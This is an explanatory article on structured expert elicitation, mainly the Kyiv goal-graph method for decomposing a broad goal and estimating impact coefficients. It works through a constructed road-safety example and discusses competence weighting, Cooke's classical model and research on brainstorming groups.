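# Structured group elicitation: how a panel of experts breaks down a goal and estimates impacts

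## What the method is for and who takes part

Structured group elicitation builds a model of a broad goal from the judgements of several experts. An organiser asks a panel which conditions help or hinder the goal, asks the same question about each of those conditions, and then asks how strong each effect is. A computer uses the answers to calculate how much any particular action would contribute to the broad goal. One detailed version comes from the Institute for Information Recording of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine, in Kyiv. Delphi surveys, the analytic hierarchy process and decision analysis partly overlap with this method.

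### Goals without a formula

The Kyiv researchers use the term "weakly structured domain" for a field with no agreed formula for success and too little data for a statistical model. National security is an example. Nobody has agreed on how to measure success, each case is in some respects the first of its kind, and conditions change while planners are still studying them. People's reactions are also part of the problem and are hard to quantify. A haulage firm that wants to burn less fuel, by contrast, can measure consumption, fit an equation and calculate how much a lower speed would save.

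Tsyganok, Astakhov and colleagues argue in *Knowledge Transfer Platform Toolkit for Strategic Planning*, a November 2022 conference paper, that a significant amount of the knowledge about such fields has never been written down, and that only particular specialists have some of it, from experience and intuition. They want a group because no single person, however well qualified, has all of this knowledge.

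National security is one field where the Kyiv group has tried this. Ukraine published its first assessment of its future security environment in 2021, looking ahead to 2030. In *An Approach to Security Environment Forecasting Based on Structuring of Foresight Process*, Tsyganok, Hryhorenko and colleagues propose building the model behind such assessments from expert judgement, with "Ensure State Security" as the top goal. They stress that each expert can contribute the part he or she knows without mastering the whole problem. This is convenient, but it also means that nobody on the panel vouches for the whole model. The paper concludes that practice has confirmed that forecasting in this way is possible. Its evidence is a model and the software that processes it, and it does not compare any forecast with later events.

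In the Kyiv procedure, experts provide estimates where data are lacking. If reliable figures show what a sub-goal contributes, in the same units as the goal above it, the procedure uses those figures instead of asking the panel. This is partly for practical reasons. *Usage of Decision Support Systems for Conflicts Modelling during Information Operations Recognition* (2019) describes expert work as expensive and slow, and adds that a small group takes even more time because the organisers then have to look into each member's competence.

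### An example and its vocabulary

The example that follows is constructed. It describes no real city, and no published study supplies its numbers. A city council wants to halve road deaths within five years, and three factors affect that goal:

- A: lower driving speeds
- B: safer junctions
- C: more night-time traffic, which works against the goal

Halving road deaths is the main goal. A, B and C are sub-goals, meaning conditions or factors that directly affect the goal above them, for better or worse. In this literature, a "goal" is any state of affairs that can come about to a greater or lesser extent and that affects something else in the model. It can therefore be something the council is not aiming for, such as more night-time traffic.

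The direct effect of a sub-goal on the goal above it is its impact. An impact has a sign, positive if achieving the sub-goal helps and negative if it hinders, so A and B are positive and C is negative. It also has a size, the impact coefficient, which the Kyiv papers call the partial coefficient of influence. Coefficients are relative. Within a group of compatible sub-goals, the absolute values add up to 1:

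|w_A| + |w_B| + |w_C| = 1, with w_A and w_B above zero and w_C below it.

Sub-goals are compatible if achieving one does not rule out achieving another. A city can have slower cars, better junctions and busier nights at the same time, so A, B and C form one group. Two designs for the same junction would exclude each other, so they would go into separate groups as alternative ways of reaching the same goal. Because the absolute values add up to 1, a coefficient is a share of the influence within its group. A coefficient of 0.5 for lower speeds would mean that they have half of the influence the panel sees among these three factors, not that they prevent half of the deaths.

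In the model, a project is a sub-goal that the panel does not break down further because someone can act on it directly. Rebuilding one named junction as a roundabout is a project because the council can order it, but "safer junctions" is too broad an instruction to give to a contractor. Tsyganok and colleagues tie the definition to duration and cost, both of which someone can estimate for a project.

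The goal graph is a diagram with a point for every goal and an arrow from each sub-goal to the goal it affects. Strictly speaking it is a network, because a project can serve more than one goal. Speed cameras at junctions, for example, would serve both A and B, so they need two arrows. The graph can also contain loops, but mostly it looks like an upside-down tree, with the main goal at the top and the projects at the ends of the branches. *Usage of Decision Support Systems for Conflicts Modelling*, which covers a conflict between two parties, draws positive impacts as solid black arrows and negative ones as dashed red arrows. In its graph, the main goal has a black arrow coming from one party's goal and a red arrow from the other's.

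Finally, each goal has a degree of achievement, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the goal has been achieved at a given time. If the city starts from 40 road deaths a year, 20 deaths would count as 1 and 30 as 0.5, provided that partial progress counts in proportion. The Kyiv model also allows threshold goals, which have no effect on the goals above them until their degree of achievement passes a certain level.

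The example is easier in one way than the cases the method is meant for, because road deaths can be counted and the council will know after five years whether it succeeded. Tsyganok and colleagues advise planners to make the main goal qualitative, meaning that it has no unit of measurement. A ministry whose goal is state security, for example, will find it harder to judge whether it succeeded.

### Who does what

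The decision-maker is the person or body that sets the main goal and uses the result. In the example this is the city council; the Kyiv papers mention state leaders, politicians and business people. The decision-maker's powers also determine where the branches of the graph end, because a project has to lie within those powers. If the council has no say over car design, better brakes cannot be one of its projects.

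Experts usually come from a narrow field and have no reason to know about decision-support methods. A panel on road deaths might include a highway engineer, a traffic police officer, an emergency doctor and someone who runs night buses. They contribute what they know about roads and injuries, as far as possible in their own terms.

The knowledge engineer works between the council and the panel, running the elicitation, putting questions to the experts and building the model from their answers. In the planning paper by Tsyganok and colleagues, the knowledge engineer also forms the panel, closes a round of questions once enough experts have answered, and supervises the grouping of differently worded answers that mean the same thing. The knowledge engineer also decides which sub-goals are compatible and whether an impact is positive or negative. Once the structure is in place, the panel's remaining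 task is to estimate the impact coefficients and the delays before impacts take effect.

Some Kyiv versions of the method leave the sign of an impact to the panel, and others do not. Leaving it to the panel seems safer in the road example. A knowledge engineer would probably mark night-time traffic as a hindrance, since more cars in the dark means more chances of a crash. The police officer might object that the worst night-time crashes happen on empty roads, where people drive fast. A wrong sign does more damage than a slightly wrong coefficient, because it makes the model count a harm as a benefit.

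A similar worry applies to the top level of the graph. In their security model, Tsyganok and colleagues suggest that the knowledge engineer can fill it in without the analysts, from a ready-made list of seven headings: diplomatic, information, military, economic, financial, intelligence and law enforcement. This saves a round of questions, but every later question to the panel then starts from headings the panel did not choose, and a threat that fits none of them may never come up.

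The Kyiv group uses two programs. Experts in different places use Consensus-2, a web system, to propose sub-goals and give estimates, and the system records what each of them did. Solon-3 does the calculations on the finished model, which the group calls a knowledge base. Neither program has any built-in information about road safety, so if the panel overrates junctions, the error will carry through to the result for the main goal.

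### The procedure in outline

1. **Set the goal.** The decision-maker states the main goal and the period in which to reach it.
2. **Choose the panel.** The knowledge engineer, often together with the decision-maker, finds people who know the relevant parts of the field.
3. **Decompose.** The experts name the sub-goals that directly affect the main goal, then do the same for each sub-goal, until only projects are left at the ends of the branches.
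4. **Estimate impacts.** Each impact receives a sign and a coefficient, usually from experts who compare sub-goals two at a time.
5. **Check and combine.** The knowledge engineer checks whether each expert's comparisons fit together and whether the experts are close enough to one another, goes back to them if not, and merges the estimates.
6. **Calculate.** The software works upwards from the projects to the main goal and rates each project by the difference it makes there.

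In practice the steps overlap. The knowledge engineer can form a new panel for each sub-goal, so that the emergency doctor does not have to discuss kerb heights. Tsyganok and colleagues, who write for strategic planners, also continue past the last step. They add the cost and duration of every project, look for the way to divide a fixed budget that most advances the main goal, and let the planner correct the result.

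### Where the method comes from

The practice of questioning a panel in rounds goes back to the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. As Yastrebov and Rakhmankulov (1975) describe it in *The Expert Analysis Procedure for Defining the Scientific Structure*, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, receives a summary of the others' answers, and then answers again, several times if necessary. The answers are anonymous to stop people from drifting towards the majority or clinging to an opinion because they have already voiced it in public.

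The two authors also saw drawbacks in Delphi: it takes a long time, excludes face-to-face discussion, and seeks an average opinion where the differences might be more informative. Their own variant groups the experts into camps by their answers and invites a "typical expert" from each camp to a meeting. Delphi contributed a way of questioning a group, but it did not by itself show how one goal depends on another.

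In the 1960s the American company Honeywell built a relevance-tree planning system called PATTERN (Planning Assistance Through Technical Evaluation of Relevance Numbers) to connect national military and scientific objectives with the shortcomings of existing technology. Honeywell's experts wrote a two-volume scenario of the future, then used it as background for judging thousands of separate items in the tree. *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* outlines the original technique, in which analysts developed criteria for each node, gave each criterion a weight, and gave each alternative a relevance number. The study adapts PATTERN for its own tree, which runs from Soviet national goals down to working-level military tasks.

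Expert forecasting also had a history in Soviet cybernetics, the study of control and computation. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, published "Prediction on the basis of expert estimates" in the cybernetics journal *Kibernetika* in 1969. Galas' and Morozov (1979) cited it in the same journal ten years later, in *Using the method of expert estimates*.

The Ukrainian paper *Development of the Procedure for Integrated Application of Scenario Prediction Methods* (Kovalenko, Davydenko and Shved, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of diagram. A tree of objectives starts from the main objective and works down, while a prediction graph starts from events at the bottom and works up. The goal graph shares features of both, since the panel builds it from the top down and the software calculates it from the bottom up.

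The American mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. It too arranges a decision in levels, but people compare two items at a time instead of stating weights directly. The scale runs from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme dominance, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. Saaty added a test of whether one person's comparisons are consistent with each other. The Kyiv group also uses pairwise comparison, but lets experts choose how fine a scale to use.

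V. G. Totsenko published the Kyiv method in 2001, in a paper on planning research and development, as the "method of goal dynamic evaluation of alternatives". Its central idea, according to Tsyganok and colleagues, is to have software calculate the main goal's degree of achievement with every project complete, repeat the calculation with one project missing, and take the difference as that project's rating. Projects therefore don't need a common list of criteria. The council could compare a roundabout with a campaign against drink-driving, although they share little besides their effect on road deaths.

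"Dynamic" refers to time. Each impact can have a delay, so a lower speed limit might rank first after one year, while a junction rebuilding programme might rank first after five.

Later work extended this core. The Institute for Information Recording's *Development of structural-purposeful theory of dynamic utility for making decisions* (2006), a research report from a project that Totsenko headed, takes into account the probability that a project will go ahead, and weighs threats as well as opportunities. Tsyganok's *Enhancements to the Targeted Dynamic Alternatives Estimation Method* (2013) made it possible to include half-finished projects and to rate a project against any goal in the graph. The council could therefore use the model to estimate how a roundabout affects junction safety alone, and the highway engineer can check that estimate against experience.

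## Choosing, weighting and preparing the experts

Before asking the first question, the knowledge engineer has to decide which experts to consult, how much weight to give each one's answers, and what they need to know about the procedure.

### Putting the panel together

Recruiters can use the main goal to identify which fields the panel should cover. A road panel with nobody from emergency medicine, for example, will probably miss that field's sub-goals. Recruiters often take volunteers, a manager's nominees or people from a single institution. Bulgakova and Zosimov warn in their 2025 conference paper, *Designing expert selection for business-process reengineering*, that such panels have gaps and biases that sound calculation cannot correct later.

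In *An Overview of Decision Support Software*, Kadenko, Tsyganok and colleagues mention co-authorship networks, which show who has published with whom, as one way for the decision-maker to find experts. These networks would help the council find a highway researcher it had never heard of, but not the person who runs the night buses. People who have written papers together may also share assumptions.

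Bulgakova and Zosimov propose a stricter routine in which recruiters describe all candidates in the same terms, set admission thresholds in advance and log every decision. They illustrate it with eight invented candidates. To be admitted, a candidate needs a competence score of at least 70 out of 100, a risk score (for bias, conflicts of interest and organisational constraints) of at most 0.30, and time to take part. Four candidates qualify, and the final panel of three must cover business processes, data and law, with no more than two members from the same institution.

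Three of the eight are data specialists, with competence scores of 82, 74 and 71. The first fails on risk, and the second would be the third panel member from one institution, so the candidate who scored 71 gets the seat. The routine gives up some competence to gain independence. Because the data are invented, the example cannot show whether this improves a panel's answers.

The risk score is partly meant to detect motivational bias, which is error caused by an expert's stake in the answer, whether or not the expert is aware of it. Someone from a company that sells speed cameras has a reason to give lower speeds a high coefficient, because that raises the rating of every camera project. But excluding everyone with an interest could leave no one on the panel in a small field. The night bus operator has an interest in how the council treats night-time traffic, but also knows more about that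 traffic than anyone else. One compromise would be to let such people propose sub-goals, which the others can reject, but not estimate coefficients in the branch that affects their business.

Tsyganok points out in *Decision-Making Support for Strategic Planning* that if each sub-goal has its own group of experts, the groups can work at the same time and one person can belong to several. The drawback is that each group is small. Twelve experts divided among four branches, with no overlap, leave three per branch, so one person's mistake or commercial interest has a large effect on the group's estimates.

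Experts who divide the work must also agree on some things first. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) sets out the conditions for a related kind of model, in which each panel supplies probabilities for one part of a system. The panels must agree on which policies are under consideration, how to value the outcomes, how the parts of the system fit together, and who is expert on what. In the Kyiv method, the goal graph shows how the parts fit together, but the decision-maker and the knowledge engineer choose who is expert on what. A highway engineer who thinks the police know little about junctions can express this only by giving them a low competence rating.

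### The Kyiv competence score

The score combines what experts think of themselves, what their colleagues think of them, and their record. Dodonov, Lande and colleagues (2017), in *Information Operations Recognition*, give Totsenko's approach as

k = s(x₁b + x₂v)

where k is the expert's relative competence, s is the self-assessment, b is an objective component for experience and achievements, and v is the assessment by the other members of the group. The coefficients x₁ and x₂ set the relative importance of the record and the colleagues' opinion.

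Suppose, using invented numbers, that x₁ and x₂ are both 0.5. The police officer has a self-assessment of 0.9, a record of 0.5 and a rating from colleagues of 0.7, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The emergency doctor has a self-assessment of 0.6, a record of 0.7 and a rating from colleagues of 0.8, which gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The doctor has a better record and a higher rating from colleagues, but the officer's answers count for 20% more because the self-assessment multiplies everything else.

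In *Defining the relative expert competence during aggregation of pair-wise comparisons*, Kadenko and Tsyganok (2017) conclude that these three components are not enough, and they also give more weight to experts whose comparisons are complete, consistent, close to those of the other experts, and made on a finer scale. In *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-Wise Comparisons*, Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues (2017) weight each comparison by log₂ N, where N is the number of grades on the scale the expert chose. A comparison on a nine-grade scale therefore counts twice as much as one on a three-grade scale. They assume that experts who pick a finer scale are more confident in their knowledge of that comparison.

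That may be true, but confidence doesn't establish accuracy, and none of these additions checks answers against known facts. An expert who gave consistent, detailed but wrong answers would score well, and one who was right when the rest of the panel was wrong would be given less weight for disagreeing.

### When the weights change the result

Competence scores take time to collect, so the Kyiv group used simulation to test when a knowledge engineer can do without them. *Significance of Expert Competence Consideration While Group Decision-Making Using AHP*, which Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk presented at a 2011 symposium, describes the design. A journal version followed in 2012.

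The researchers chose "true" weights for three to nine items and calculated the pairwise comparisons they implied. Each simulated expert received a copy of these comparisons with random errors, which averaged about 33% and were below 100% in 95% of cases. The researchers rounded the answers to Saaty's scale and pooled them twice, once weighting all experts equally and once weighting each expert by a randomly drawn competence value. They ran 200 repetitions and varied the panel size from 3 to 200 experts.

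With about 50 experts or more, the two pooled results differed by less than 5% under both error distributions that Tsyganok and colleagues tried. Earlier work on direct estimates of a single object had put the threshold at about 30 experts, provided that no expert's error exceeded 20%. Tsyganok and colleagues conclude that small panels, which are usual in weakly structured domains, have to take competence into account.

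The simulation does not fully support this, because the researchers drew the competence values at random, with no link to the size of an expert's errors. A "competent" expert was therefore no more accurate than any other. The result shows how far weights can move an estimate, but not whether they move it towards the truth. Whether the competence score reflects accuracy matters more in smaller panels. In a panel of five, weighting could improve the estimate a great deal or do just as much damage.

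### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out in the book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions.

1. The analyst collects questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts do not know, but the analyst knows or will learn before the study ends. The road panel might have to say by what percentage injury crashes fell in another city after it lowered its speed limit.
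2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true answer lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one.
3. The analyst counts where the true answers fall. If an expert judges his or her own uncertainty well, about 5% will lie below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value.
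4. The analyst turns the mismatch between the expected and actual shares into a calibration score. This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance.
5. The analyst measures informativeness, meaning how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a background distribution, often one that spreads them evenly over a wide range. Narrower ranges score higher.
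6. The analyst multiplies calibration by informativeness to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero. The analyst sets the cut-off where the pooled estimate scores best on the test questions.

To find the calibration score, the analyst first calculates 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the actual share of answers in range i of the four ranges, and pᵢ is the expected share. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds this number.

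On 20 questions, an expert gets a calibration score of about 0.83 if two true answers lie below the expert's low values, eight and nine lie in the two middle ranges, and one lies above the high value. If the counts are four, six, six and four, the score is about 0.006. Because calibration scores can differ by such large factors, and informativeness usually varies much less, an expert can rarely make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. In the long run, experts get their best expected score only by stating their true beliefs, which gives some protection against motivational bias.

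Between 2006 and 2015, analysts ran 33 professionally contracted studies using this model, involving 320 experts, or about ten per study. Of these experts, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. In 25 of the 33 studies, however, at least one expert scored above 0.05, so most panels included someone who was well calibrated.

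The size of the benefit from weighting experts on this basis is less clear. Testing the weights on the same questions that produced them is bound to favour them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore used 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, and averaged the results over the possible splits. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

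Performance weighting's advantage came from informativeness. On the held-out questions, its estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but had only about three quarters of their statistical accuracy. A council that mainly wants to avoid being surprised by the outcome could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Robert Clemen had raised doubts earlier, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He left out one test question at a time in 14 studies and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question. The later results with larger held-out sets favour performance weights on the combined score, though they still show the loss of statistical accuracy.

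The Kyiv method has a more basic obstacle, because nobody observes an impact coefficient. If the panel says that lower speeds have half of the influence on road deaths, the council has no true value to compare this with. It could instead test the experts on crash statistics and assume that those who do well also judge shares of influence well. That assumption is plausible for road safety, but for state security it would be hard even to find suitable test questions.

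### Reputation and accuracy

Without test questions, knowledge engineers judge experts by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed on who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Burgman and colleagues recommend using broadly defined groups, structured questions and feedback rather than relying on the most highly regarded people.

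A later comparison, based on only a few studies, supports this. Cooke and Aspinall (2013) report that where panel members had ranked one another, the group's ranking was negatively correlated with measured performance. Weights based on how often other researchers cite an expert have done about as well as equal weights, so collecting them brought little benefit.

Experience can still help, however. In a 1988 study, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs gave experienced and inexperienced specialists questions from their field and general-knowledge questions from an almanac. The experienced group did much better on the field questions and about the same on the almanac questions. Scores on the almanac questions did not predict scores on the field questions, so a general quiz cannot replace test questions about roads.

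These findings cast some doubt on the Kyiv score, which depends heavily on self-assessment and colleagues' opinions. They suggest choosing panel members by reputation and experience, then weighting them equally unless they have answered test questions. In a small panel, this would at least avoid the damage bad weights can do.

### Overconfidence and what training does

Most of the poor calibration scores come from overconfidence, meaning that people give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked students for ranges that should have contained the true answer 98% of the time. The true answer fell outside the range about four times in ten. After the students saw their results and tried again with new questions, this dropped to about one in five, still about ten times the intended rate.

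Changing how the question is asked also helps reduce overconfidence. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists for a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then asked how confident they were that the range contained the true value. Across three small studies with a total of 79 participants, ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the true value 68% of the time.

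In the Kyiv procedure, experts estimate how many times stronger one impact is than another, without giving ranges. They can express doubt only by choosing a coarser scale or skipping a comparison, and either choice reduces their weight. This makes sense if experts know when they are unsure, but overconfident experts do not, so they will keep choosing the fine scale and making every comparison. The knowledge engineer could identify them by asking a few range questions during the briefing.

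### Briefing the panel

Dodonov and colleagues recommend coaching sessions before the elicitation, in which the organiser ideally explains the whole procedure, including how the software will turn the estimates into recommendations. Dodonov and colleagues expect experts who understand this to trust the process more and to give answers in the required form more easily. If the police officer forgets that a coefficient is only a share of influence, for instance, he or she may answer a different question than the doctor does.

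Experts who have interests of their own and know how the software rates projects also know which comparisons to exaggerate. Cooke's model offers some protection because experts who exaggerate on the test questions get less weight, but the Kyiv score has no such safeguard. Hiding the calculation would be a poor remedy because experts could then not spot a result that misrepresents their judgements. It is probably better to explain it and ask for written reasons, which Cooke's analysts collect anyway.

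Practice questions belong in the same session. Bulgakova and Zosimov note that SHELF, a protocol for facilitated group elicitation, includes calibration tasks. For the Kyiv method, the experts could compare quantities whose ratios the organiser knows, such as last year's crash totals in four districts, and then see how far off their estimates were.

The organiser also has to tell the experts who will see their answers. Studies that use Cooke's model usually publish the experts' names but not who gave which answer, though they keep a record of this for reviewers to check. In the Kyiv system, Tsyganok keeps the experts anonymous to one another by having them work remotely, so that no dominant member sways the rest. The knowledge engineer can still see who entered what.

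Full anonymity is hard to combine with the competence score, because experts must know who their colleagues are to rate them. The organiser can collect the ratings with names first, then leave names off the estimates. In a group of three, though, the doctor will probably still recognise the police officer's answers.

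## Breaking the goal down, step by step

The panel breaks down the main goal and then each sub-goal using the same procedure, so any weakness in that procedure will recur throughout the model.

### One round in Consensus-2

Tsyganok, Khrollenko and colleagues, in *Strategic Planning Technology* (2023), divide a round into three stages.

1. **Listing.** Each expert works alone. The expert first looks through the goals already in the graph and picks any that strongly affect the goal under discussion, which proposes a new arrow between the two. He or she then adds whatever is missing. The knowledge engineer closes this stage when enough experts have finished.
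2. **Merging.** Experts describe the same thing in different words, so the knowledge engineer sorts the wordings into groups with the same meaning, usually with help from language software. A wording that resembles no other forms a group by itself.
3. **Choosing.** In each group, every expert picks the best wording or "None", which means that the factor has too little influence to include. The system pools the choices, for instance by a vote that gives competent experts more weight. The knowledge engineer ends the stage when the choices agree closely enough.

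Suppose the road panel has four members with equal votes and the graph contains only the main goal, halving road deaths. The highway engineer lists "lower driving speeds", "safer junction layouts" and "smoother road surfaces". The police officer lists "drivers keep to the speed limit" and "safer junctions". The emergency doctor lists "slower traffic", "more cars on the road at night" and "faster ambulances". The night bus operator lists "more night-time traffic" and "junctions where drivers can see pedestrians". The knowledge engineer sorts these ten wordings into five groups, and the panel votes.

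| Group | Votes for each wording | "None" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Lower driving speeds 3, slower traffic 1, drivers keep to the speed limit 0 | 0 | Lower driving speeds |
| Junctions | Safer junctions 3, safer junction layouts 1, junctions where drivers can see pedestrians 0 | 0 | Safer junctions |
| Night traffic | More night-time traffic 2, more cars on the road at night 1 | 1 | More night-time traffic |
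| Road surface | Smoother road surfaces 1 | 3 | Left out |
| Ambulances | Faster ambulances 1 | 3 | Left out |

The three remaining sub-goals are A, B and C from the original example. The knowledge engineer made some debatable choices in the merging stage. Drivers could keep to the speed limit without driving any slower on average, if most of them already do, and the council could reduce speeds by lowering the limit itself. "Junctions where drivers can see pedestrians" is only one part of "safer junctions". The panel can bring it back when breaking down that sub-goal, if someone remembers it.

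The "None" option also has problems. The police officer chose it for night traffic because they were unsure whether the impact is positive or negative, but the vote counts as a judgement that the impact is small. The doctor was the only panel member who knew much about ambulances, and three people who knew less voted the item out. A simple majority is a poor way to decide on items that only one member knows well. The knowledge engineer could at least ask the doctor for a written reason and show it to the others before they vote.

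A simple count can also go wrong when a group contains several wordings. If five experts vote and three want the factor included but each prefers a different wording, "None" wins with two votes. It would be safer to first count all the wordings together against "None", and then choose among them.

### Separate lists or a meeting

The four experts don't simply meet for an hour, because people talking in a group usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed the opposite in 1957, saying that an average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups that talk with "nominal groups", in which the same number of people work alone and the researchers pool their ideas, counting duplicates once.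 The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

In the first of their own experiments, 48 German school students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Among students who expected an individual assessment, groups of four that talked together averaged 32 different ideas, while groups of four whose members worked separately averaged 84. The groups that talked averaged 3 ideas that scored well on originality and feasibility, and the groups that worked separately averaged 13. Each average comes from only three groups, but a large gap appeared again in the later experiments.

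The fourth experiment was designed to find the cause. Sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some of them were in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking.

| Condition | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for others to finish, able to hear them | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for others to finish, unable to hear them | 46 |
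| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn accounted for most of the loss, and hearing the other members made no significant difference. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so a shortage of time alone does not explain the loss. According to a later review, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), waiting interferes with people's thinking. Across the wider research, the loss is greater in larger groups and when people speak their ideas rather than write them down. Consensus-2 avoids most of this loss because all the experts can write at once.

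Fear of criticism also reduced the number of ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, students working alone on ways to improve life in the suburbs averaged 63 ideas, but only 31 if they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. Experts might also hold back if they suspect that their lists will count towards a competence score.

These results support separate listing, but a panel differs from the student groups in two ways. The students were trying to produce as many ideas as possible, whereas the panel needs a short list of strong influences. The students in a group also probably knew much the same things, while members of a mixed panel know different things. A remark about ambulances might remind the highway engineer of a road too narrow for them to pass. The 2014 review found evidence that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones once nobody has to wait to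 speak. The knowledge engineer could therefore show the merged list to the panel and invite additions before the vote.

Having more ideas to choose from helps only if the panel chooses well. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, found that nominal groups' ideas were more original as well as more numerous. But according to the 2014 review, people selecting from a list prefer feasible ideas to original ones. If experts behave the same way, the vote will remove some of the unusual sub-goals that separate listing produces.

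The nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, combines separate work with a meeting. Participants write their lists in silence, then take turns reading out one item at a time until every item is on a board. They discuss what the items mean, then vote on or rank them in private. Consensus-2 has the silent listing and the private vote, but not the discussion. In the road example, discussion would have let someone ask the police officer whether keeping to the speed limit meant the same as driving more slowly. A written query through the system could do this too, without revealing who wrote the item.

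### Which influences are big enough

Experts need to know roughly how strong an influence must be before they list it. In the 2022 planning paper, Tsyganok and colleagues treat an influence as negligible if it makes up no more than 10% of the total influence on the goal. The 2023 paper instead describes impacts of no more than 10% as the significant ones. That must be a mistake, because the same passage includes an instruction for experts to list only the most significant influences.

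Tsyganok and colleagues connect the rule to the next stage, in which experts compare sub-goals two at a time. They expect these comparisons to be reliable only if the two sub-goals' influences are of the same order of magnitude. Few people can say confidently whether one factor matters 40 or 60 times as much as another.

If a goal has n sub-goals and each has more than 10% of the influence, the largest share must be below 1 − 0.1(n − 1), so the largest influence is less than 11 − n times the smallest. With two sub-goals, this ratio is below 9, which fits the nine-point scale of the analytic hierarchy process. With seven, it is below 4, and with nine, it is below 2.

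The knowledge engineer can use this as a check. If a panel keeps nine sub-goals and later judges one to be five times as strong as another, at least one of the nine must have less than 10% of the influence.

However, small influences can add up. Suppose that five factors each have 8% of the influence on road deaths. The rule removes all five, which together account for 40% of the total. The remaining coefficients must add up to 1, so a sub-goal such as lower speeds, with a true share of 30%, would receive a coefficient of 0.5. The remaining sub-goals would keep their ranking, but the model would overstate the influence of each.

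Whether a factor passes the 10% test also depends on how broadly the expert words it. If faster ambulances and better trauma care each had 6% of the influence, both would drop out. Combined as "better care after a crash", they would have 12% and stay in, and the panel could separate them again one level down. The doctor might have kept ambulances in the model by proposing the broader item. It is therefore worth checking whether any of the items removed by "None" belong together.

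A more basic difficulty is that the experts have to apply the rule before anyone has estimated the impacts. Tsyganok and Minas (2026), in *Subject Domain Model Structure in Group Modeling*, accept that listing a sub-goal already involves a rough estimate of its impact. For future work, they suggest removing any sub-goal with an impact below 10% after the group has made its estimates. In that case, it would make sense for the group to let doubtful items such as faster ambulances through the first vote and decide on them once it has the estimates.

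The order of removal would matter in close cases. If two sub-goals each have 9.5%, removing one raises the other to about 10.5%, so it would stay. The knowledge engineer would have to decide in advance whether to remove such sub-goals together or one at a time. Tsyganok and Minas call the 10% threshold approximate, so a panel shouldn't worry much about half a percentage point.

### Seven, plus or minus two

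The Kyiv papers also limit the number of sub-goals directly below any goal to 7 ± 2. This is a ceiling, so the three sub-goals in the road example are acceptable. The papers cite the American psychologist George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* in support of the limit.

Miller discussed several limits on what people can take in. In one type of experiment, people who heard single tones and had to identify each one from a known set began to make mistakes when the set contained more than about six tones. In another, people who heard a list once could usually repeat about seven items from memory. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two numbers was a coincidence. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for a lower memory limit of about four items when people can't rehearse or group them.

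Neither type of experiment resembles the panel's task. The experts don't have to remember the sub-goals, because the list is on a screen, and they are judging causes, not identifying tones. Miller's article therefore gives little support to a limit of seven or nine here. If short-term memory were the constraint, Cowan's figure would suggest a limit of about four.

A better reason to limit the number of sub-goals is that comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons for five sub-goals, 21 for seven and 36 for nine, and an expert is likely to get tired or careless. Another is that the 10% rule allows at most nine, since ten sub-goals cannot all have more than 10% of the influence.

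Real panels do produce longer lists. Dodonov and colleagues report a Consensus-2 exercise on a suspected information operation against the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine, in which the panel arrived at 15 components. Three were attacks on particular people at the academy, and four contrasted the academy's results or achievements with those of other organisations. In their model, the analysts put at least some of the components under intermediate goals, such as discrediting the academy's scientific results. Adding a level keeps each group small without discarding any components, but someone has to choose the headings, which the panel may not have proposed.

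### When to stop splitting

After each round, the knowledge engineer decides which of the new sub-goals need another round. Dodonov and colleagues recommend asking the expert whether a sub-goal is already a project or can be broken down further.

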